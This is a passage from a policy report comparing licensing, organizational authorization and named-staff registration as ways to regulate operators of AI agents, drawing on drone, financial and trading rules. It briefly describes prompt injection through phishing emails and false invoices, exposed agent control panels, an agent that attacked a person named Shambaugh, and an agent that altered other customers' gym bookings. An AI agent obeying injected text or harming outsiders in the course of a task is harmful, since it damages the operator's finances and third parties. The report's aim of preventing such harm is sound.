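The best available basis for a syllabus is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is meant for organizations, but most of it would suit this owner.

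Permissions would come first. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent will read, which is called prompt injection. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an email-reading agent to download malicious software. If all fifty agents have full access to the business's systems, one such email could lead any of them to empty the bank account. The owner should know to keep agents that read outside email away from the bank, and to make the paying agents check every request against a list of approved suppliers, in case an email agent passes on a false invoice. The spending limit also has to be on the account, because a limit of $1,000 a day for each agent would still allow fifty agents to spend $50,000 a day.

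A second topic is isolation, which means running agents where they can't reach the rest of the computer. Owners may have to set this up themselves. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, a popular free agent program, has isolation off by default and runs commands without asking the user. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to anyone on the internet. An intruder could read months of private messages and change what the owner saw on the screen. *Agents Unleashed* attributes such problems to a combination of insecure design and inexperienced users, so a license would address only part of the cause.

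The exam should also cover the limits of isolation. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but did nothing for Shambaugh. A syllabus copied from ordinary computer security would teach operators to protect themselves, when the reason for a license is to protect others.

The owner should keep a copy of the customer database that no agent can alter, and should have practiced restoring it. An owner who needs to stop fifty agents quickly may do better to cancel their access to the bank and the email system than to find and stop each one. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, part of an Australian government standard, adds that shutting an agent down properly includes removing its stored memory and its tools.

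The owner also has to decide what to check. If each agent takes 200 actions a day, an invented but modest figure, the fifty take 10,000. Approving each one in ten seconds would take nearly 28 hours a day. If only payments, deletions and messages to new contacts need approval, and they make up 1% of actions, approving them takes about 17 minutes. For the rest, the owner needs to be able to read the log of what the agents did and find where something first went wrong. After an incident, the owner should know when to tell the bank, the AI provider and any customers affected.

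Much of this could be a practical test. An examiner could give the candidate a simulated firm, plant a fraudulent email in the inbox, make one agent start deleting records, and watch how the candidate responds. Realistic conditions would be easier to stage than in a crane test because software can imitate an office cheaply. But if the exam is entirely online, as *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes, a candidate could cheat by having an agent take it. Preventing this would require supervision, perhaps at a testing center like those for commercial drone pilots, which would make the exam more expensive.

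### Who would need a license

The law also needs a rule for who must hold a license. The rule should cover the furniture-rental owner but not someone asking a chatbot for recipes. The model's power is a poor test, because both people may be using the same model.

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act is not much better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it covers agents making consequential decisions in areas such as hiring, credit, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Most agents probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). That would include an agent that answers a rental firm's email and pays its suppliers.

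*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) suggests a more promising approach, which is to regulate each type of agent by the actions it may take on its own and how long it may continue before a human steps in. A version for people might require operators to have a license if their agents can pay, publish, send messages or change other people's records without a person approving each action. The table compares this with the alternatives.

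| Trigger | Rental-firm owner | Gym user | Shambaugh's attacker | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use under EU law | Probably not | No | No | Only for uses such as screening job applicants |
| Agent spends money or signs contracts (Bovell) | Yes | Perhaps, if a booking counts as a contract | No | No |
| Agent acts on outsiders without approval for each action | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
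| The same, but only for more than ten agents | Yes | No | No | No |

The third trigger covers everyone it should, but also many people who will never hurt anybody. If one in ten (another invented figure) of Codex's five million weekly users let it act on outsiders without approval, five to twelve hours of study each would total 2.5 to 6 million hours. The fourth trigger is much less burdensome, but it would not cover either of the incidents behind the case for a license, because each involved one person with one agent.

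Two classes of license would ease this problem. Anyone whose agent acts on outsiders could take a short free test and register, much as hobbyist drone pilots do. People who run many agents, or whose agents handle other people's money or data, would take the full exam. These classes depend on what an agent may access or affect, so they avoid the objection that model types change too fast for separate classes.

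### Keeping the exam up to date

RealistSec would handle the pace of change by testing "principles, not specific products". This should work for much of the syllabus. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that the six agencies treat agent security as part of ordinary cybersecurity rather than a new discipline. Much of the agencies' advice is older than AI agents and will probably outlast the current models.

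Judging what to delegate is harder to teach once and for all. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But booking a gym class presumably looked low-risk to the person who asked for it. A task's risk depends partly on how reliable the agent is and what shortcuts it tends to take, and both can change with each new model. An exam based on a fixed list of safe tasks would therefore soon be too strict about some tasks and too lenient about others.

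ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard, so it would struggle to keep up with this. It could set the lasting principles and let the issuers update the examples and exercises every few months.

A permanent license is the weakest part of the original design. The proposal identifies no specific need for frequent renewal, but allows that "it might be wise to cap the validity" if new models change what users have to know. New models have since done so. Someone who qualified when GPT-4o was new would have studied systems that mostly answered questions, and could now legally run fifty agents. Requiring everyone to retake the whole exam each year would be excessive, since most of the principles still hold. A short refresher would be less of a burden, and providers could require it before giving a license holder access to a model that behaves very differently from the last one.

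## The case for authorizing the organization that deploys agents

Under the second position, a company that wants to run powerful agents would have to convince a regulator that it can control them, but its staff would not need licenses. The argument is that an operator's skill matters less when machines act by themselves, because nobody steers 10,000 agents by hand the way a crane operator guides each lift. Safety then depends mostly on procedures, monitoring and money to pay for damage, and organizations usually have more of all three than individuals do.

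Constant monitoring is the simplest example of a safeguard that one person can't provide. An agent that answers customers' emails may run 168 hours a week. A proposed US rule for drones would limit people to 50 hours of work a week. Under that limit, watching the agent at all times would take at least four people, so passing an exam wouldn't enable an accountant who works alone to do it.

A lawsuit can take only what the operator has. If an agent does $2 million of damage to strangers and its operator has $40,000, the victims recover only 2% of their loss. The operator also has little financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. A regulator can refuse permission to a company that lacks insurance or reserves, but it would have to check, because a company can also be a shell with no money.

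Organizations can prevent more harm than lone operators because they can put more procedures in place. If a fault in a model leads an agent to delete a customer database, a lone operator's main defense is a backup. A bank could also have tested the model on copied data, required a second person to approve deletion rights, and kept someone on duty to stop the agent. Because organizations can reasonably be expected to prevent more harm, a larger share of the harm their agents cause counts as the operator's failing. Authorizing organizations could therefore address a larger share of harm than licensing individuals could.

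### Drones that fly out of sight

The most detailed model is Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Currently, a certified small-drone pilot needs a waiver for such flights. DRONELIFE explains that a company's waiver had to be in one person's name, which made that person responsible for flights across the company. Pilot Institute, a drone-training company, describes pipeline operators who manage 20 separate waivers to keep their inspections going.

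Part 108 would give the permission to the company. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), lower-risk operations would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly, and higher-risk ones would need a certificate. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), lists the limits for each of the eight kinds of permit.

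| Permit | Heaviest drone | Most drones in use | Most crowded area allowed (1 is remote, 5 is a big-city downtown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Farm work, such as spraying | 1,320 pounds | 10 | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 pounds | 1 | 3 |

A delivery company that wanted to fly 101 drones would need a certificate. The FAA would review its plans thoroughly and supervise it more closely. The company would also need a training program and a safety management system, which is a documented routine for finding and reducing hazards.

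Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the safety of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who watch the drones and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. DroneXL (2025) reports that a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone's make and model in the past year, and that the company itself would judge whether its supervisor was qualified. Both would have to pass a federal security check, which can include fingerprints and criminal records. The government would therefore check people's backgrounds and leave employers to judge their competence. *The AI Driver's Licence* instead proposes an exam with no background check.

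The FAA would drop the pilot certificate because the pilot has less and less to do. A coordinator would have no joystick and could give only simple commands, such as a new altitude or heading, so a flying test would measure a skill the job doesn't use. It would keep its written exam for ordinary small-drone pilots because they mostly fly by hand, as individuals, and may not know the rules. The same reasoning would support treating an accountant who directs one agent differently from a company that leaves thousands running unattended.

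Part 108 sets no single limit on how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The manufacturer's manual would state a ratio of drones to coordinators, and the FAA would consider plans to fly several drones case by case. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, adds that a company may not give a coordinator more drones than that person can manage safely in both normal conditions and emergencies. Nobody has to watch the drones if the manufacturer's instructions don't require a coordinator and the FAA accepts those instructions.

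The emergency condition would matter a great deal for AI agents because many of them can fail at once. A ratio based on an average day would allow far too many agents per person. If each agent needs two minutes of human help in an eight-hour day, and the requests arrive one after another, one person can just about handle 240 agents. But if a faulty software update stops all 240 at nine in the morning, the last one waits until five in the afternoon.

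It is also unclear who could set the ratio for agents. A drone's manufacturer knows the whole machine, but an AI model's developer doesn't know which tools and passwords a deployer will add. The deployer would therefore have to propose a ratio and defend it to the regulator.

Part 108 would also give the FAA information that exams can't. Companies would have to report losses of control, security breaches and any damage above $500, and record which staff were assigned to each flight. If ten companies reported that the same model of drone had drifted off course, the FAA could act before anyone was hurt. A regulator of AI agents would get similar warnings if deployers had to report unauthorized payments or deletions.

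### Objections to the drone rule

The rule is not yet in force, so there is no safety record to judge it by. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3, 2026 that the final version had been under White House review since July 10 and the legal deadline was December 7. The proposal had drawn more than a million comments by January 2026, according to the federal government's official record (FAA, 2025).

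Many pilots object to the right-of-way rules. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. NAAA, an association of agricultural pilots, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft."

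*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a more general flaw behind this dispute. The FAA would decide largely by population density whether a drone must be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone could hit, but not to the chance of a midair collision, since low-flying aircraft can be common over empty farmland. Tiers based on the number of AI agents could have the same flaw. The number indicates how hard the agents are to supervise, but one agent that can change a hospital's prescriptions may be more dangerous than a hundred that sort invoices.

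Another objection to authorizing companies instead of licensing people is that companies could get by with minimal training. Pilot Institute raised this with the FAA, according to another article from DroneXL (2025). It pointed out that dispatchers for crewed aircraft need 200 hours of training and a federal certificate, and it wants flight coordinators to hold the small-drone certificate plus an extra rating. Pilot Institute sells drone training, so it would gain from such a rule. But a coalition of aviation groups also asked the FAA to certify key staff, according to Moore, writing for the pilots' association AOPA.

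The history of crane rules supports these critics, since OSHA eventually stopped relying on employers' judgment alone. The FAA would have more leverage than OSHA had, because a drone company would need the FAA's permission to operate, while a construction firm never needed OSHA's permission to use a crane. But that leverage depends on inspections, and Daleo (2026), in *The Great Drone Debate*, reports doubts about whether the FAA could enforce its rules once long-distance flights became common. CSIS raises the same concern.

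Drone companies complain that the proposal is too strict. A later note from DLA Piper (2025) reports that the proposal gives them no clear way to move from existing waivers to the new system, and that many oppose the ban on manual control. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment hosted by the Heritage Foundation, replies to the safety critics that long-distance flights already take place under waivers, so the rule would only formalize them. But flights under small-drone waivers still have a certified pilot, so even a perfect safety record would not show that company training alone is enough.

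Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license companies to oversee cars that drive with no user in charge. Passengers in these cars would not need a driving license.

### Agents that move money

In Britain, financial regulation already applies to some AI agents. Firms need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for activities such as giving financial advice or providing payment services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) set out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in finance.

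Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some financial products that use AI agents may need authorization at launch, and others may come to need it as they change. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is most concerned about agents that begin transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. For example, if an app that only compares savings accounts is updated to move the customer's savings to the best account every month, the company may need authorization, even though the underlying model is the same. Stan (2026) notes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider.

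This resembles Bovell's proposal, but it puts the duty on the company that provides the service instead of the agent's owner. The customer who tells the app to manage their savings needs no permission, even though they are the operator as this report uses the term. An individual can therefore benefit from the company's procedures and money without needing their own.

The FCA expects authorized firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Firms remain responsible even if another company built the AI. They also have to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept a payment that an agent has ordered. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expects Britain to need new rules on consent and liability for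 such payments, because existing identity checks are designed for human payers.

The FCA plans to keep assessing these services as they change, which is an advantage over a one-time exam. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) counted more than 20 leading AI models released between late 2025 and July 2026. A regulator that supervises a firm continuously can ask about each new model, including those released after a one-time exam would have taken place.

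Mills concluded that the regulatory framework was sound, and the firms that responded wanted clearer guidance on it rather than a new system. But the first of two gaps the review identified is that authorization depends on the activity, so a general-purpose chatbot may influence people's financial decisions without being covered. About 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, and few realize that the usual routes to compensation won't apply. TLT, another law firm, warns that this could be unfair to regulated firms, which would have duties that AI platforms with similar influence don't have. Mills's first recommendation was to secure and adapt the boundary between what needs permission and what doesn't.

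The second gap is that the FCA could approve every firm and still miss a danger to the whole market. If fifty banks use the same model, a flaw in it may lead them all to make the same mistake at once, and no single bank would see the pattern. Mills recommends that the FCA use its own AI tools to look for such patterns across firms. Personal licenses would help even less with this problem, because a careful operator does not know what the others are running.

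### Companies that act through AI

Two American proposals go further and would authorize a company to act through AI in roles that the law now reserves for people.

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law on medical AI for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical essay by Azra Bihorac, describes the law's September 2026 version. A state would license a company to provide clinical services through AI, and the most autonomous systems could diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a human supervising each case. In this report's terms, that "license" is an authorization.

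The company would first get a two-year provisional license. To move beyond that, its AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." This test is demanding in that it measures results with patients instead of exam knowledge. The company would also take on a doctor's legal relationship with the patient, so patients would know whom to hold responsible.

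Other provisions weaken these protections. If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional license based on its own sworn statement. A regulator that wanted to restrict what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote from a board that the governor appoints. The law would cap the damages that companies in the trial program owe for harms such as pain and suffering, and the doctor each company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the AI does. The argument for authorizing organizations depends on their ability to pay damages and a regulator's ability to refuse them, and the model law limits both. Earlier versions of the law failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa.

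The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published its own framework in October 2026. It also uses the term "licensing", but for permission for an AI system to perform a defined clinical task, which is closer to product approval. The AMA's separate brief on liability would make developers responsible for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and doctors for the judgments they can meaningfully make. For example, a hospital would be responsible if it used a sound scan-reading AI on children when the AI had been tested only on adults. The Cicero model is simpler for the patient, who deals with one company. The AMA's division gives each party a reason to prevent the failures within its control, though a court may have to work out whose failure caused the harm.

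*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft bill on business in general that would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", a new type of business whose legally recognized manager could be an AI agent. These companies would operate as trials under state supervision. Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by November 19, 2026. If it passed, it could matter well beyond Delaware because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there.

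A shop in San Francisco gives some idea of what such a company might look like. An agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the human staff. Under a law like Delaware's, such an agent could be the manager in law as well as in practice.

This is hard to reconcile with the case for authorization, which assumes that an organization contains people who can notice a problem and overrule the agent. If the agent is the manager, the state's supervisors may have to do some of this themselves. The draft would also exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law many of the records that companies give to regulators. Secrecy might encourage companies to report failures candidly, but outsiders would find it harder to learn from the trials or to see whether the state was supervising them properly.

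### Small firms and lone operators

The main objection to authorization is that it favors large firms and doesn't cover people who work alone. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If authorization hypothetically cost $100,000 a year, a company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it. The furniture-rental firm with fifty agents would spend 25% if its annual revenue were $400,000, and would probably give up its agents or ignore the law.

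Large firms may also help write the rules. CSIS notes that the committee whose 70 recommendations formed the basis of Part 108 included Amazon's drone-delivery business and its competitor Wing. Consulting them made sense because they know a lot about flying drones at scale, but they have no reason to object to requirements that only a big company can afford.

One reply is to adjust the requirements to the risk. Under Part 108, someone who flies a single drone for recreation would need a permit but no operations manual, operations supervisor or cybersecurity plan. Nilsson notes that a certificate holder who does every job alone would be exempt from several safety-management requirements. Even so, DroneXL doubts that the average drone user could manage the paperwork, and Pilot Institute adds that applicants would have to apply at least 120 days ahead. Because AI can change a lot in four months,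 a permit for agents should cover a type of activity rather than a particular model.

A light permit might take the furniture-rental firm an hour. The owner would list the accounts and systems that the agents can reach, set a daily limit on payments, provide a staffed phone number, and promise to report serious incidents. A bank would need a full review. The type of permit should depend on what the agents can affect as well as how many there are, so that a small firm with access to hospital records couldn't use the light version.

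Regulators could also reach small operators through the companies that serve them, as the FCA does. The accountant could use an agent from an authorized provider that watches for odd payments at night and carries insurance. This would work for people content to use such a service, but it would do little about operators who spread an agent's work over several providers, as Shambaugh's attacker did.

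How much this gap matters depends on who causes the harm. Suppose again that operators' failings cause 300 of every 1,000 units of harm, and that authorization covers 90% of the harm that organizations cause and prevents 30% of the harm it covers. If organizations cause 210 of the 300 units, authorization prevents about 57, or 5.7% of all harm. If they cause only 90, it prevents about 24, or 2.4%. The personal license in the earlier example prevented 3.6%, which falls between these two results, but all these figures are invented.

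A government could also use both systems. The FAA would keep its certificate for small-drone pilots alongside the new permissions for companies. Daleo reports that nearly half a million people have earned that certificate. For AI agents, individuals might hold personal licenses, while a company with hundreds of agents would need authorization and could train its own staff. The law would have to specify when a growing business needs authorization. Otherwise a company could avoid it by having twenty employees each run ten agents under a personal license.

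## The case for qualified, named people inside firms

The third position is a compromise between an exam for every operator and a permit for the company. Most employees could use AI agents without any qualification, but a firm would have to name the people responsible for each agent, and those people would have to pass a test. Supporters argue that when a duty falls on a whole company, everyone may assume that a colleague has checked the agent. Testing a handful of people also costs much less than testing every user.

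### The people behind trading algorithms

American stock trading already works roughly this way. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when and how to buy or sell securities and sends the orders itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most US brokerage firms must join, writes rules for those firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. FINRA required traders to pass an exam, but not the developers who wrote the software that did more and more of the trading. In 2015 FINRA pointed out that anyone making the same trades by hand would have had to register first.

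In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2016), FINRA raised concerns about trading algorithms that didn't check their orders for accuracy, sent the market excessive numbers of messages, or failed to label short sales (sales of shares the seller doesn't own). FINRA also worried that developers could claim they weren't required to know their firm's legal duties. In April 2016, the SEC approved a rule to close this gap by requiring developers to register (SEC, 2016). The rule took effect on January 30, 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. Although FINRA calls this "registration", it works as a license because developers must pass an exam before they can do the job.

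The rule covers any automated system that generates orders or does more than pass them on whole, such as a program that splits a large order into small ones to move the price less. A program that only recommends investments and can't send orders is outside the rule, however sophisticated it is. The same distinction would suit AI agents, exempting a chatbot that suggests a supplier but covering an agent that pays one.

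FINRA also limited the rule to systems that trade without material human intervention. A trade group for trading firms argued that this was too narrow because partly automated systems can cause the same problems, but FINRA preferred to start small and reconsider later. The same limit for AI agents could let a firm avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on everything the agent proposes.

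People must register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm, or if they supervise or direct that work day to day. In FINRA's main example, the head trader who decides what a strategy should do and the lead developer who runs the team that builds it must both register. The junior developers don't have to, and neither does the lead developer's boss, unless the boss is involved day to day. Staff who connect the finished program to the firm's systems are exempt, as are people who only use it. Members of a committee that approves the design are also exempt, provided one registered person is responsible for defining what the strategy should do.

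FINRA wanted each firm to have at least one person who understood both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm would obey the law as well as make money, and it let firms decide who that was. The lead developer must also answer to a registered supervisor, who can come from another department, so firms don't need every software manager to take the exam.

A firm can't avoid the rule by buying an algorithm ready-made. If an outside company did all the design, nobody at the buyer has to register as a designer, but the employee responsible for monitoring the algorithm's performance must still be registered, because FINRA requires a registered person to supervise all of a firm's trading. The firm also remains responsible for what the algorithm does. If it orders a custom-built algorithm, the employee who directs the supplier must register. According to National Law Review's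 *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration*, an employee who designs and codes a significant change to a bought algorithm must register too.

FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* still includes the requirement, although FINRA (2026) is reviewing its rules broadly. Candidates can already retake failed exams sooner, waiting 15 days instead of 30 after a first or second failure and 60 days instead of 180 after a third, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

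### A firm that buys an agent

Suppose a chain of hardware stores buys a ready-made AI agent to reorder stock and pay suppliers. A manager sets its goal, an engineer changes its instructions and permissions, and an employee watches it overnight. The table shows how the trading rule would apply to these three people and, for comparison, to two other groups.

| Person | Closest role in trading | Must register? |
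|---|---|---|
| Manager, who tells the agent to keep popular items in stock at the lowest cost | Head trader who decides what a strategy should do | Yes, if the goal changes how the agent makes decisions |
| Engineer, who rewrites its instructions and raises its payment limit | Developer who modifies a bought algorithm | Yes, unless a registered colleague is responsible for the changes |
| Night employee, who watches it and can stop it | Person who monitors a bought algorithm | Yes, if responsible for the agent overnight |
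| Store clerk, who asks it to order more paint | User of the software | No |
| The supplier's programmers | Outside developers | No |

A rule for AI agents should require a registered person to be on duty whenever the agent can act. Otherwise, the chain might argue that the manager is responsible around the clock and the night employee only watches a screen, and the agent could empty the bank account before the manager woke up. Constant cover takes five people working 40 hours a week each, so the chain would register seven in all, counting the manager and the engineer. If 300 employees use the agent, that is still far fewer than if every user needed a license.

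Whether a changed instruction is a "significant modification" is less obvious. FINRA generally counts any change to an algorithm's code that affects its logic and functioning. Changing a benchmark that the strategy uses, such as a stock index, counts, while switching to another data supplier usually doesn't. A literal reading could exclude an AI agent's instructions, which are usually in plain English rather than code. But changing "ask before paying a new supplier" to "pay new suppliers if they are cheaper" alters the agent's logic as much as new code would. A rule for agents should therefore cover any change that affects what the agent decides or does, but not minor changes such as a friendlier greeting in its emails.

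A new permission can matter even more than a new instruction. An agent that could only suggest purchases can pay for them once the engineer gives it access to the bank account. The trading rule's definition covers this kind of change, because a program that recommends trades comes under the rule once someone equips it to send orders. For AI agents, any new power to act on outsiders should count as a significant modification.

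Applying FINRA's lenient treatment of data suppliers to agents would be a mistake. A new price feed rarely changes how a trading algorithm works, but a new source of text can expose an agent to prompt injection. Connecting an agent to the inbox where a firm receives invoices should count as a significant change.

The most awkward case is an update to the underlying model. If the supplier makes the update, nobody at the chain has modified anything, but the agent's behavior may change more than after any edit by the engineer. Under the trading rule, the safeguard inside the firm would be the person monitoring the agent, who might not know about the update. A better rule would treat adopting a new model as a modification and require the engineer to test the agent before the chain uses it again. Suppliers would then have to announce updates in advance or let customers delay them.

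### What the exam tests

The exam for traders and algorithm developers is mostly about securities law. According to FINRA's *Securities Trader Qualification Examination (Series 57) Content Outline* (2024), it has 50 scored multiple-choice questions and lasts an hour and 45 minutes. Forty-one questions cover trading, and nine cover records, reporting and settlement. The syllabus includes market manipulation, short sales and the controls that check orders before they reach the market, but not testing software or shutting down a faulty program. The outline describes the exam as a test for entry-level traders, who also have to pass a general exam on the securities industry.

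FINRA gave developers a trader's exam because even an algorithm that never malfunctions can break the law if nobody built the legal limits into it. But ignorance of the law usually has little to do with why an agent deletes a customer database. The hardware chain's engineer needs to know how to limit permissions, keep backups and test changes. The trading rule is therefore more useful for deciding who should be tested than for deciding what the test should cover.

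The amount of harm an exam prevents could depend heavily on what it covers. Suppose, as before, that operators' failings cause 300 of every 1,000 units of harm and that organizations account for 210 of those, a third from ignorance of the law and the rest from poor technical safeguards. If every firm complied and an exam prevented 30% of the harm from the failings it covered, an exam on the law alone would prevent 21 units, or 2.1% of all harm. An exam on both subjects would prevent 63 units, or 6.3%. These figures are invented too. People preparing for a broader exam might also learn each subject less well.

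### Doubts about the trading rule

Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm, told FINRA that registration wouldn't prevent improper trades. It said strong controls on the systems were the best protection, and proposed training technology staff without registering them. It also warned that good developers would avoid jobs that required the exam, leaving less qualified people to write the algorithms. FINRA agreed that controls were critical but considered education equally important, and did not accept in-house training as a substitute for an exam. To limit the burden, it applied the requirement only to the people primarily responsible.

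Susquehanna's warning could also apply to AI agents. An engineer who can work for a software company without an exam may not want to take one to work for a chain of hardware stores. An exam in useful technical skills might put off fewer engineers than one in securities law, because they could see its relevance to their work.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested concentrating on the firms that could affect the market most. He also proposed making new rules temporary because financial technology changes so fast. FINRA declined, saying that it regularly reviews the exams and the continuing education requirements. That answer is less convincing for AI agents, whose abilities can change within months.

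Hardly anyone in this debate offered numbers. FINRA asked firms how many people would have to register and what compliance would cost, but received no estimates. It predicted that better education would reduce violations, and the SEC approved the rule in the belief that it "may reduce" them. Neither estimated by how much, and the approval documents could not include results because the rule had not yet taken effect. In its 2026 filing on retakes, FINRA reported that more than 70% of candidates pass its three most popular exams on the first attempt, but it didn't examine whether qualified people cause fewer violations.

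A fall in violations after 2017 would not prove that registration worked either. In March 2015, the month it first proposed registration, FINRA also published guidance on how firms should test and supervise their algorithms, and any improvement could have come from that guidance. The rule is good evidence that a regulator can identify and test the people behind automated systems, but it doesn't establish that the systems behave better as a result.

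The rule also relies on FINRA's existing power over brokerage firms. Candidates can't take the trader's exam unless a member firm sponsors them, so an accountant who works alone couldn't qualify under a similar system. A hardware chain doesn't belong to anything like FINRA. To apply a similar rule to every business, a government would have to set up a new register or give the job to regulators that already supervise particular industries, such as the financial regulators that oversee banks deploying agents.

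### Europe's duties without an exam

The European Union's AI Act also calls for firms to have competent people, but doesn't require them to pass an exam. It contains a general duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, and a stricter duty on human oversight of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU weakened the literacy duty and postponed the oversight duty.

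From February 2025, EU law required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, only requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", not to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers explained that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

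The literacy duty applies to businesses of every size, including those that only use a chatbot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a definition of a deployer that excludes only personal, non-professional use. The definition therefore includes an accountant who works alone, though a duty to train staff has little practical effect on someone without employees.

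*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI literacy duty doesn't require firms to use a standard course, get an outside certificate or appoint an AI officer. Firms also don't face regular checks in advance. The regulator still advises them to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm.

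The oversight duty is closer to the idea of a named, qualified person. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

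These duties do not apply yet. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

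The hardware chain's stock-ordering agent is probably not high-risk, so only the literacy duty would apply to it. But suppose the engineer tells the same general-purpose agent to rank job applicants. Once the European high-risk rules start to apply, that new purpose could make the chain the legal provider of a high-risk system, with a manufacturer's duties to have the system assessed and to run a quality management system. The American approach would instead require a qualified person to make the change.

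### Competence that nobody tests in advance

Suppose the hardware chain's night employee doesn't know how to cut off the agent's access to the bank. A practical exam could reveal this before the employee's first shift. Under a duty of competence like the EU's, the employer judges the employee's competence and may not discover a mistake until the agent starts overpaying suppliers. The authorities could then penalize the firm, but the money might be gone.

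A duty of this kind works mainly by making firms fear being held responsible afterwards. It should influence a careful firm with a reputation to protect, but it has less effect on a firm that doesn't expect an inspection or doesn't realize how little its staff know. American crane rules once relied on a similar duty, which an advisory committee judged ineffective. Overseers also have no license that can be withdrawn, so one who is dismissed for carelessness can do the same job at another firm.

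A duty of competence has two advantages over a license. It can require knowledge of the particular agent and keep up with each new model, while an exam for the whole economy has to be general. It can also require the firm to give the overseer authority. If only the manager may stop the agent, a night employee with a perfect exam score is little use, and naming that employee mainly gives the firm someone to blame.

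A law could combine the two approaches, as the crane rules now do. After the hardware chain's staff had passed an independent exam, the chain would record that each registered person had practiced stopping this particular agent and was allowed to do so without asking permission. It would repeat the exercise whenever the model changed significantly.

This would be easiest for firms large enough to divide the work. In the furniture-rental firm with fifty agents, the owner sets the goals, changes the permissions and watches for trouble. The owner would have to pass the exam, so for a business that small, the rule would amount to an individual license.

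## The case against licensing operators

Unlike the first three positions, the fourth would not require anyone to get permission or pass a test before running a powerful agent. Its supporters argue that governments should control agents and models instead of the people who run them, that courts can make those people pay for harm afterwards, and that licensing does more harm than good. Each argument can be right or wrong independently of the others, and they sometimes conflict. For example, the objection that licenses protect big companies is also a reason to hesitate before licensing AI developers.

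### Controlling the product

A few companies train the most capable models, while millions of people run agents on them. One fix to a product protects careless users as well as careful ones, without requiring any of them to study. For example, if the developer of the agent that booked gym classes in Australia had made it ask before changing another customer's booking, it wouldn't have mattered whether the user had passed an exam.

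*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes setting such limits through "autonomy certificates". It ranks agents on five levels by how much they leave to the user. At the lowest level, the user makes the plan and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the agent works alone but needs approval for consequential actions. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off in an emergency. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may work, given its model, instructions, tools and setting.

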